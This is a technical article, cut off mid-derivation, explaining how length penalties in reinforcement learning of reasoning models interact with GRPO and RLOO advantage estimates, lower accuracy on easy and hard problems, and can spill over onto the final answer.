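# Side effects of length penalties in the reinforcement learning of reasoning models

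## Reasoning models and the rewards that shorten them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before giving the final answer meant for the user. On a math problem, the trace can run to thousands of words of calculation, second attempts and checks. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring text more likely. A length penalty is any part of that score that favors shorter outputs. Developers add one because long traces are slow and expensive to generate. Researchers have found that the penalty can also lower accuracy, abruptly in some training runs, and change the answer that the user reads.

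### How training scores an output

Formatting separates the trace from the answer. To train the model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used a template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. One reward was for correctness, which a program checked by comparing math answers with known solutions or running submitted code against test cases. The other, weighted equally, was for keeping the reasoning inside its tags. Both rewards followed simple rules, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

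A rollout is one complete output sampled during training, and the rollouts sampled for the same problem form a group. DeepSeek drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every training step. Each rollout receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than its group. The update makes the rollout's text more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

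The most common way to compute advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $n$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and mean reward $\bar r$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

If two of four rollouts are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers therefore get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning.

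Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. A decisive step and a wasted one get the same push, and so do the trace and the final answer. The full objective, which the training procedure maximizes, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\ell_i}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i}\min\big(u_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

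where $\ell_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens and $u_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one step, and the last term charges the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

An older alternative skips the division by the standard deviation. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models. It compares each rollout with the average of the others:

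$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The second form shows that the RLOO advantage is the numerator of GRPO's times a constant, without GRPO's denominator. If one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. If eight are correct, each gets 1 under GRPO and 0.53 under RLOO. GRPO thus puts extra weight on problems where nearly all rollouts scored alike. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias, but adds that dropping the division weakens the signal from hard problems with only a few correct attempts. A length penalty makes the choice more delicate, because rewards within a group of equally correct answers then differ only because of length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) connects sudden falls in both length and accuracy to GRPO's normalization in such cases.

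### Why developers penalize length

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average output grew steadily longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Some of the growth came from a higher length limit. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens partway through training, output length and accuracy both jumped. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) describes longer outputs as a general tendency of this kind of training that raises the cost of both training and use.

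The algorithm itself may contribute to longer responses. *OR Else* (2026) credits Dr. GRPO, a corrected variant, with identifying a bias in GRPO that can favor them. One source of such a bias is the factor $1/\ell_i$ in the objective above. It divides a wrong rollout's negative advantage by the rollout's length, so each token in a wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly as each token in one of 1,000.

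Reinforcement learning does not always make outputs longer, though. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) trained two small models using reinforcement learning with no length penalty, and the outputs got shorter on two benchmarks. The models had learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1 and had not been through reinforcement learning before. Arora and Zanette suspect that the result is due either to this earlier training or to training problems that were too easy.

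Longer outputs cost more money to generate and make users wait longer. In the usual architecture, the computation for attention (the step in which each new token draws on all earlier ones) grows with the square of the length, and the memory for earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length. Arora and Zanette warn that a company could end up serving a reasoning model at a loss.

Some of this text also appears to be overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) treats overthinking as a well-known fault of reasoning models. When Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter model for 1 + 1, it produced more than a page. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the extra reasoning did harm. A model with a budget of 2,000 tokens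 was asked for the fewest miles someone can walk in February at four miles every third day. It used 453 tokens to understand the question and 354 to reach an answer of 40, when the correct answer is 36. It then used 991 tokens to check its answer and ran out during a second attempt.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tried to measure the surplus. They cut each correct trace into $N$ steps, stopped the model after step 1, then after step 2 and so on, and forced it to answer each time. If $k^\star$ is the first step after which the forced answer is correct, the redundancy of the trace is

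$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}.$$

A 20-step trace that suffices after step 4 is 80% redundant. Across four open models and two math benchmarks, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the median trace needed only its first step. Redundancy fell as problems got harder, but it was still 46% to 85% on the hardest level of one benchmark.

These figures probably overstate how much reasoning a developer could safely cut. If the first step is enough, the model may have needed hardly any reasoning to answer, so the measure reflects an easy problem as much as a wasteful trace. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, answered from the same partial traces, redundancy dropped to between 31% and 60%. The sample also excludes the 640 of 2,520 traces that ended in a wrong answer, where further checking might have helped.

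Zhai and colleagues attribute overly long reasoning to rewards that score only the answer, since these do not penalize extra steps. They prove that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under any such reward, and they propose subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of reasoning. The proof can only apply where more reasoning keeps increasing the chance of success at least slightly. Trained models do not always meet this condition; Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length. Still, a reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to stop early.

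Whether a length penalty can save tokens without reducing accuracy depends on the difficulty of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, before any length training. Length made almost no difference to accuracy on easy questions, and accuracy on the hardest questions was low at every length. On questions that the model solved some of the time, attempts much shorter or much longer than the average correct one were less accurate. A penalty applied equally to all questions will therefore save tokens harmlessly on easy questions but put accuracy at risk on those the model solves only some of the time.

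### The main penalty designs

Most of the designs in use date from the first half of 2025, and experiments in 2026 still start from them. In the formulas below, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the length in tokens.

The simplest design, which Zhai and colleagues recommend, is the reward $c-\lambda\ell$. It subtracts the same penalty, $\lambda$, for each token on every problem, whether or not the answer is right.

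In January 2025, Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi k1.5 with a reward that scored each rollout's length relative to the others in its group. The shortest rollout gets a length score of +0.5, the longest gets −0.5, and the rest fall in between. A correct rollout keeps its score, whether positive or negative. A wrong one keeps it only if it is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus but a long one is still penalized.

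Arora and Zanette penalize length only in correct answers. They take the length of a correct rollout, subtract the mean length of the correct rollouts for that problem, divide by their standard deviation, and pass the result through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. They then multiply this value by $\alpha$ and subtract it from the reward. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct answer of any length still earns more reward than a wrong one. Comparing lengths within a problem also avoids penalizing hard problems, which need long traces, more than easy ones.

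Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, tie the price to difficulty. Their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) multiplies the cost per token by the share of the group that solved the problem, with a floor of one over the group size. In a group of 16, a token on a problem that every rollout solves costs 16 times as much as a token on a problem that one rollout solves, or none. (The paper's abstract has the penalty scaling inversely with the solve rate; the formula and the experiments go the other way.)

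*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts the target length in the prompt, as an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. L1-Exact penalizes deviation in either direction, so extra length lowers the reward only above the target. With the paper's coefficient of 0.0003, an output 1,000 tokens off target loses 0.3 of its reward score. A correct answer more than about 3,300 tokens off scores below a wrong answer that hits the target exactly. L1-Max treats the target as a ceiling and gives wrong answers zero reward at any length.

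ThinkPrune, the method of Hou and colleagues, uses a hard length limit, such as 4,000 tokens, instead of a graded penalty. It discards everything past the limit before the program looks for an answer, so a rollout that has not answered by then gets zero reward, even if its reasoning is sound. Developers can tighten the limit over several rounds of training.

| Design | Reward | Length counted | Effect on wrong answers |
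|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per token (Zhai and colleagues) | $c-\lambda\ell$ | Trace | Longer ones score lower |
| Kimi k1.5 | $c+w\,s$ if correct, $c+w\min(0,s)$ if wrong, with $s=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$ | Whole output | Those past the midpoint of the group's range score lower |
| Correct-only (Arora and Zanette) | $c\left[1-\alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{\ell-\mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)\right]$ | Whole output | None |
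| ALP (Xiang and colleagues), solve rate $p$, group size $n$ | $c-\beta\,\ell\,\max(p,1/n)$ | Whole output | Longer ones score lower |
| L1-Exact (Aggarwal and Welleck), target $m$ | $c-\alpha\,\lvert m-\ell\rvert$ | Whole output | Those far from the target score lower |
| L1-Max (Aggarwal and Welleck), ceiling $m$ | $c\cdot\mathrm{clip}(\alpha(m-\ell)+0.5,\,0,\,1)$ | Whole output | None |
| ThinkPrune (Hou and colleagues), limit $L$ | $c$, judged on the first $L$ tokens | Whole output | None |

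Nearly all the formulas count every token the model generates (third column), although papers on these methods describe them as shortening the reasoning. Arora and Zanette give a practical reason: the final answer is typically not formally separated from the chain of thought. An explanation written for the user is therefore penalized as much per token as a redundant check in the chain of thought.

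The following example illustrates the last column. Four rollouts answer the same problem, two correctly and two wrongly. The fixed penalty is 0.0001 per token, and the correct-only penalty uses $\alpha=0.2$, which is within the range Arora and Zanette tested. The advantages follow GRPO and use the standard deviation of all four rewards. For simplicity, both penalties use the same token count for each rollout.

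| Rollout | Tokens | Reward, fixed cost | Advantage | Reward, correct-only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1,000 | 0.90 | +1.14 | 0.95 | +1.10 |
| B, correct | 3,000 | 0.70 | +0.79 | 0.85 | +0.89 |
| C, wrong | 1,000 | −0.10 | −0.61 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D, wrong | 5,000 | −0.50 | −1.31 | 0 | −1.00 |

Without any penalty, the advantages of A, B, C and D would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. Both penalties favor A over B, as intended. But the fixed penalty also discourages the long failure D about twice as strongly as the short failure C, so training favors quick wrong answers relative to long, unsuccessful attempts. The correct-only penalty discourages C and D equally. Under a ThinkPrune limit of 2,000 tokens, B would lose its whole reward and count as a failure along with C and D.

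### The math benchmarks

Most measurements of what these penalties do come from five sets of math problems, chosen because a program can check the answers.

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems in seven subjects, graded from level 1 to level 5. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are contests for school students, and researchers commonly use 40 problems from 2023. Strong entrants go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics. Length studies usually use only its English, text-only mathematics problems, of which there are about 675.

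Hou and colleagues ran three models on four of the five tests before any pruning. The results for two of the models, QwQ-32B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, give a sense of how difficult the tests are.

| Benchmark | Problems | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: mean tokens | QwQ-32B: accuracy | QwQ-32B: mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 82.9% | 5,560 | 95.1% | 4,289 |
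| AMC | 40 | 70.3% | 10,030 | 97.5% | 7,442 |
| OlympiadBench | about 675 | 44.7% | 11,526 | 71.1% | 9,497 |
| AIME | 30 | 29.4% | 15,484 | 78.8% | 13,822 |

GSM8K is easier than all of these. On MATH-500 and AMC the larger model has little left to gain, so a penalty that damages its reasoning on hard problems could go almost unnoticed there. AIME leaves more room for a drop to show, but it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, against 0.2 on MATH-500. Researchers sample many outputs per problem to steady the estimate (10 for Arora and Zanette, 64 for Hou and colleagues), but the score still rests on the same few problems. Xiang and colleagues pooled the 2024 and 2025 exams to get 60. Averages across benchmarks have the same weakness. Hou and colleagues weight their four benchmarks equally, so a single AIME problem can move the overall figure by 0.8 points.

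## How a length term acts in the training update

A length penalty can lower accuracy even when training works as designed, because the output that earns the most reward may be too short to be reliable. GRPO can lower accuracy further when it turns rewards into advantages, because on some problems it gives length far more weight than the developer's coefficient alone would.

### The length that earns the most reward

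As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model's chance of solving a problem rises with the length $L$ of its output as

$$p(L)=1-e^{-L/\tau}.$$

The constant $\tau$ represents a problem's difficulty, and each additional $\tau$ tokens reduce the remaining chance of failure by 63%. In this example, $\tau$ is 500 tokens for an easy problem and 5,000 for a hard one. Without a penalty, a longer output is always better, and an output of 16,000 tokens solves the hard problem 96% of the time.

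Now subtract a fixed cost $\lambda$ for each token of every rollout, right or wrong. The expected reward, $p(L)-\lambda L$, peaks at the length where one more token adds exactly as much to the chance of success as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$L^\star=\tau\ln\frac{1}{\lambda\tau},\qquad p(L^\star)=1-\lambda\tau.$$

The penalty lowers the model's accuracy by $\lambda\tau$, which is ten times as large on the hard problem as on the easy one. Once $\lambda\tau$ reaches 1, the penalty on even the first token equals the accuracy it adds, and the best output is empty.

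A correct-only penalty of the same size changes the expected reward to $p(L)(1-\lambda L)$. The table compares the two designs at two prices.

| Penalty per token | Easy problem: best length | Accuracy | Hard problem: best length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20,000, every rollout | 1,840 | 97.5% | 6,930 | 75% |
| 1/20,000, correct only | 1,810 | 97.3% | 6,530 | 73% |
| 1/5,000, every rollout | 1,150 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
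| 1/5,000, correct only | 1,090 | 89% | 2,210 | 36% |

At the higher per-token penalty, the fixed penalty for attempting a problem makes the hard problem not worth attempting, while the easy one keeps 90%. The correct-only penalty never has this result because it doesn't penalize failed attempts, so trying always has a higher expected reward than writing nothing. At the lower per-token penalty, however, it reduces accuracy on both problems slightly more than the other penalty does, because each extra token also shrinks the reward for succeeding.

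The length penalty is working as specified. A coefficient of 1/20,000 makes one correct answer worth 20,000 saved tokens, and a developer who accepts that trade-off should also accept 75% on the hard problem.

Arora and Zanette kept their coefficient below 1 so that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but this does not help either. The ordering applies to finished outputs, so training can still favor a lower chance of success in return for a higher reward when the model succeeds. In the last row of the table, a correct answer of 2,210 tokens earns 0.56 and a wrong one earns nothing, yet the model fails 64% of the time.

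The table assumes that the model can choose a separate length for each problem. If it met the two problems equally often and could not tell them apart, it would have to use the same length for both. With a penalty of 1/20,000 per token on every rollout, the best single length would be about 3,550 tokens, at which the model would solve the easy problem 99.9% of the time and the hard one 51% of the time. It would use more tokens on the easy problem and solve the hard one less often than if it could choose a length for each.

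ALP reduces the loss of accuracy by penalizing length less on problems that the model rarely solves. Suppose the penalty per token is $\lambda$ times the solve rate, and each group is large enough that a single rollout barely affects that rate. Accuracy then settles at $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$. With $\lambda = 1/5{,}000$, that is 91% on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one.

A training run reported in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) fits this account. The run used Arora and Zanette's penalty, and accuracy on the training problems at first fell while the total reward rose.

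### Rewards that leave the optimum alone

Adding a term to a reward does not have to move the optimum. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$. For a language model, a state is the problem plus the text so far. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

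$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the training objective discounts later rewards. With $\gamma=1$, the payments over a whole attempt add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every attempt ends at the same potential, this total is the same for all attempts at a problem, so it cannot change which of them is best. The same paper proves a converse: any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

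A length penalty is one of those other additions. To write a per-token penalty as a difference in potentials, set $\Phi$ to $-\lambda$ times the number of tokens so far. Each new token then lowers the reward by $\lambda$, but every attempt has to end at the same final potential, say zero, so the last step adds back everything that was subtracted. At 0.0001 per token, a 3,000-token attempt would lose 0.3 along the way and regain 0.3 at the end. An ordinary length penalty omits this final addition. With it, the total reward would not favor shorter outputs, so a developer who wants them has to change the optimum.

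Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, do so deliberately. Their potential is the share of trial answers that come out right when the model has to stop reasoning at a given point. In place of the constant $\gamma$ they use a factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as a segment of reasoning gets longer. The payment for a segment is then roughly

$$\big[\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s),$$

the progress made minus a charge for length. Before the overall weighting, the longest segments cost 0.09 when the potential is 0.9 but only 0.01 when it is 0.1. Length is therefore cheap while the model is still far from a solution, which is where a fixed price does the most harm in the example above. On three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, Ai and colleagues measured accuracy 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points above plain GRPO with 23% to 32% fewer tokens. The method also distributes credit unevenly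 among the tokens of a segment, so the whole gain may not come from the cheaper early reasoning.

### How the coefficient cancels

Everything so far concerns the reward. The update adds an effect of its own, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write the reward as $R+\lambda S$, where $R$ is correctness and $S$ is a score that is higher for shorter outputs. The advantage is then

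$$A=\frac{\Delta R+\lambda\,\Delta S}{\mathrm{std}(R+\lambda S)},$$

where $\Delta$ marks a rollout's difference from its group's mean. If the group contains both right and wrong answers and $\lambda$ is small, differences in $R$ dominate the denominator, and length counts roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, $R$ is the same for every rollout and drops out. What remains is

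$$A=\frac{\lambda\,\Delta S}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(S)}=\frac{\Delta S}{\mathrm{std}(S)},$$

and the coefficient has canceled. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same result for a penalty on the reasoning that follows the model's first complete answer. They include the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The coefficient matters again only if it is so tiny that $\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(S)$ is comparable to that constant.

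For example, a group might contain four correct rollouts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, with a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward of correct rollouts only. A second case adds a wrong rollout to the group.

| Rollout | Advantage in a group of four, any coefficient | With a wrong rollout, 0.0001 per token | With a wrong rollout, 0.00001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1.34 | +0.95 | +0.54 |
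| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.45 | +0.63 | +0.51 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | −0.45 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | −1.34 | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Wrong | (absent) | −1.90 | −2.00 |

In the all-correct group, the shortest and longest rollouts differ by 2.68 whatever the coefficient. If one answer is wrong, the difference falls to 0.95 at the larger coefficient and 0.08 at the smaller one. Correctness then dominates again, and the coefficient controls the strength of the length penalty, as the developer intended.

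The size of the length differences also cancels, so four correct rollouts of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would get the same advantages as those in the table. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in reward, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

There is a limit to how large a standardized advantage can get. In a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to $G$. If one of them is $z$, the other $G-1$ sum to $-z$, so their squares sum to at least $z^2/(G-1)$. Hence

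$$z^2+\frac{z^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |z|\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit on an advantage is 3.87 for a group of 16 and 1.73 for a group of four. These values use a standard deviation that divides by $G$, as in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026); dividing by $G-1$ makes the limit slightly lower. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* attributes sudden collapses to unbounded advantages, which this limit rules out. However, the advantage's sensitivity to length can grow without limit. When lengths vary by about a thousand tokens, one extra token changes an advantage by about a thousandth, but when they vary by about one token, it changes the advantage by about 1.

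### Easy problems

All-correct groups are common on easy problems. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all 16 attempts right in 85% of groups. That share falls to 44% at a solve rate of 95%, and to one group in 65,536 at a solve rate of 50%.

With a reward for correctness alone, a group whose answers are all right drops out of training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update from a group is then proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, so it shrinks as the rewards become more alike. In a group of 16, the average size of an advantage is 1 when half the answers are right, 0.48 when 15 are right and 0 when all are. Any length term raises that 0, to 0.87 if the 16 lengths are evenly spaced. An all-correct group then pushes the model toward shorter answers more strongly than a group with one error pushes it away from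 the error. As the model improves, more groups become all correct, and the pressure to shorten answers grows.

Once outputs become too short, errors should return. Groups then contain both correct and incorrect answers, so correctness again influences the update and counteracts the pressure to shorten. But in a group of 16, this protection is weak while errors are rarer than about one in 24, because most groups then contain none. The algebra therefore predicts some loss of accuracy on problems that the model used to solve almost every time.

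Li, Lou and colleagues observed a much larger one. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's penalty, using GRPO to compute advantages, and compared it with plain GRPO.

| Training | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: mean tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Coefficient 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
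| Coefficient 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |

A coefficient 20 times larger made MATH-500 outputs only 6% shorter, as expected if the coefficient mostly cancels. The accuracy loss occurred on the easier benchmark, whereas the calculation of the best length predicts it on hard problems. In one of the damaged outputs, the model was asked to rotate $7+2i$ by 90 degrees about the origin. It wrote a single line of reasoning, "7cos90 -2i sin90=0-2i", and answered $-2i$, but the correct result is $-2+7i$.

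Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the penalty itself, which standardizes lengths before GRPO standardizes rewards. On easy problems, where lengths hardly vary, a few extra tokens therefore count as a large deviation. Because of the cancellation, GRPO alone has the same effect in an all-correct group, so their explanation extends to any penalty proportional to length. But the algebra for a single problem can't fully explain a fall to 60.5%, because with errors that frequent, correctness would again have dominated the updates from most groups. The model may have learned to write short answers on the easiest training problems and then done the same on others.

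The cancellation is only partial over a whole training run, because many groups contain both right and wrong answers. Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 250 steps at two coefficients, 0.0002 and 0.0005. The smaller coefficient gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller length reduction. For their final models they switched to Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a variant of GRPO that updates only on these mixed groups. This filtering restores the coefficient's influence but also discards the easy problems on which shorter outputs would be safest.

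### Problems the model never solves

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all 16 attempts wrong in 85% of groups. If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, every reward in such a group is zero and the group has no effect on the update. If the penalty applies to every rollout, four wrong answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, from shortest to longest, just as four correct answers of the same lengths would. Training then makes the shortest wrong answer more probable, although nothing in the group shows that a shorter attempt is any closer to a solution.

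GRPO's division by length strengthens this: each token of the 1,000-token failure gets four times the push of each token of the 4,000-token one.

Successes are rare here, but a lone correct rollout among 16 has an advantage close to the limit of 3.87, so a long one can counteract many small pushes toward brevity. Whether long successes do so depends on how often they occur, and a model that has already shortened its attempts will produce them less often.

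Some penalties that look mild on failures are not mild under GRPO. ALP applies a sixteenth of its full penalty when none of 16 rollouts succeeds. That factor is the same for the whole group, so standardization cancels it, and a problem that the model never solves gets as strong a push toward brevity as one that it always solves. The Kimi k1.5 reward gives no bonus to short wrong answers, but standardizing it in a group of four failures with the lengths above produces advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so the short failures are still reinforced.

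### Correct rollouts with negative advantages

In a group with both correct and wrong answers, a length penalty can give a long correct answer a below-average reward. Suppose a correct rollout gets a reward of 1 minus 0.0001 per token, and a wrong one gets 0 regardless of length. Three correct rollouts of 1,000 tokens get 0.9 each, a correct one of 4,000 tokens gets 0.6, and a wrong one gets 0. The mean is 0.66, so the long correct rollout has a negative advantage, −0.17 after division by the standard deviation. Without the penalty, its advantage would have been +0.5.

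Let $q$ be the share of the group that is correct and $\bar\ell$ the mean length of the correct rollouts. Before any division, a correct rollout of length $\ell$ has the advantage

$$(1-q)-\lambda(\ell-q\bar\ell),$$

an expression that Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, also derive. The advantage turns negative when $\ell$ exceeds $q\bar\ell+(1-q)/\lambda$. In the example, the threshold is 3,400 tokens. If only a quarter of the group were correct, it would be more than 7,500. If every rollout were correct, the threshold would be the mean length itself. Li, Lou and colleagues prove that the last case holds for their penalty too, however small the coefficient. In their training data, even with a weak penalty, the share of correct rollouts with positive advantages fell as the group's solve rate rose. Negative advantages for correct work are thus mainly a feature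 of problems that the model usually solves.

It is not clear how much harm negative advantages on correct rollouts do, although *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls them the root cause of accuracy loss under length penalties. A negative advantage does not by itself show that the update is biased. RLOO's baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts, which does not depend on the rollout being scored, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. In the example, the other four rollouts average 0.675. The long correct rollout earned less than that, so making it less likely raises the expected reward and moves training toward the shorter optimum.

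When a length penalty gives a correct rollout a negative advantage, every token gets that same advantage, including those in the steps that led to the right answer. The model may then become less likely to take those steps, even on harder problems that need them.

### Estimators that do not divide

RLOO and Dr. GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the coefficient still scales the length term's effect in every group. At 0.0001 per token, RLOO gives the four correct rollouts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens advantages of +0.20, +0.07, −0.07 and −0.20. At 0.00001, each is a tenth as large. The long correct rollouts still have negative advantages, but an all-correct group can no longer outweigh groups that contain both correct and wrong rollouts. If the penalty applies to every rollout, it also favors shorter wrong answers in all-wrong groups, again in proportion to the coefficient.

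*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained with RLOO and gave each correct answer a bonus of $\alpha/\ell^{\gamma}$, which falls more slowly as the output length $\ell$ grows. With $\alpha=4$ and $\gamma=0.5$, lengthening an answer from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the bonus by 0.068, while lengthening it from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by 0.008. The bonus therefore puts little pressure on problems that need long reasoning. GRPO would remove this effect in groups where every answer is correct, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would scale the small difference up to the size of the large one.

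Arora and Zanette's penalty, which they used with RLOO, is an intermediate case. It standardizes lengths inside the reward, so a spread of three tokens still counts as much as a spread of 3,000. But its coefficient does not cancel, and when it is set to 0.2, the four correct rollouts get advantages of at most 0.08 in magnitude. The GRPO experiments of Li, Lou and colleagues therefore do not show that the original method would damage MATH-500 accuracy as badly as it was damaged in those experiments.

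Skipping the division weakens the signal from rare successes. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lone correct answer in a group of 64 to 128 answers loses up to nine-tenths of its advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier.

When the reward depends only on correctness, the choice of normalization may hardly matter. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several normalizations on a 1-billion-parameter model and found little difference in accuracy after 80 steps. That comparison had no length term, so it did not include the all-correct groups in which the division matters most.

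### How accuracy depends on length

The predicted effect of a length penalty depends on how accuracy varies with length, which the algebra takes as given. For example, if a problem needs at least 3,000 tokens, shorter outputs always fail, and longer ones succeed 90% of the time, then with a penalty of 1/5,000 per token on every rollout, the best length is 3,000 tokens and accuracy stays at 90%. The same penalty reduced accuracy on the hard problem in the first illustration to zero. Above about 1/3,300 per token, the penalty outweighs the expected reward from attempting the 3,000-token problem, and accuracy drops from 90% to zero in one step. If accuracy instead peaks at an intermediate length, as Nohara and colleagues often found, a mild penalty could raise accuracy.

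Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, measured part of such a curve. They split a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 at points where the model was unsure of the next token, discarded the last segments and had the model answer from the rest. Removing 26.8% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, and removing 67.4% lowered it by 8.6 points.

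These figures roughly match a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, like the exponential one. But they are averages over 500 problems, and a mixture of problems that each fail abruptly at a different length would produce the same smooth curve. Training a model to write a shorter trace also differs from cutting a finished one, because the trained model might find a more compact method or drop early steps that truncation leaves in place.

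## How a penalty on reasoning can reach the final answer

Developers add length penalties to shorten the reasoning trace, but a penalty can also change the final answer that users read. This can happen in four ways.

A length penalty affects the final answer most directly when it counts the answer's tokens too, as nearly all the designs above do. Even some selective methods can penalize the answer. Jiang and colleagues put an extra penalty on uncertain tokens in the part of a correct rollout that runs past the length of an efficient rollout from the same group. They measure both lengths over the full output, and the answer comes last, so the excess always includes at least the end of the answer.

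A penalty computed only from the reasoning trace still affects the answer's tokens, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also points out this limitation.

The model also uses the same weights to write the trace and the answer, so an update that shortens one may change how it writes the other. Finally, the model writes its answer after the trace and draws on it, so a shorter trace gives it different material to use.

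Spillover, in the strict sense, is a change in one part of the output caused by a reward computed on another part. A penalty that counts the answer's tokens puts direct pressure on the answer, so its effect there is not spillover. The possible routes for spillover are the shared advantage, the shared weights, and the conditioning of the answer on the reasoning trace. A short derivation shows that the shared advantage matters much less than it seems to.

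### Splitting the update in two

Let $z$ be the trace, $y$ the final answer, and $|z|$ and $|y|$ their lengths in tokens. For a given problem, the model writes $z$ with probability $\pi(z)$ and then $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid z)$. The gradient of the expected reward $r$ is the direction in which training would move the weights if it could average over unlimited fresh rollouts. It splits into a trace term and an answer term:

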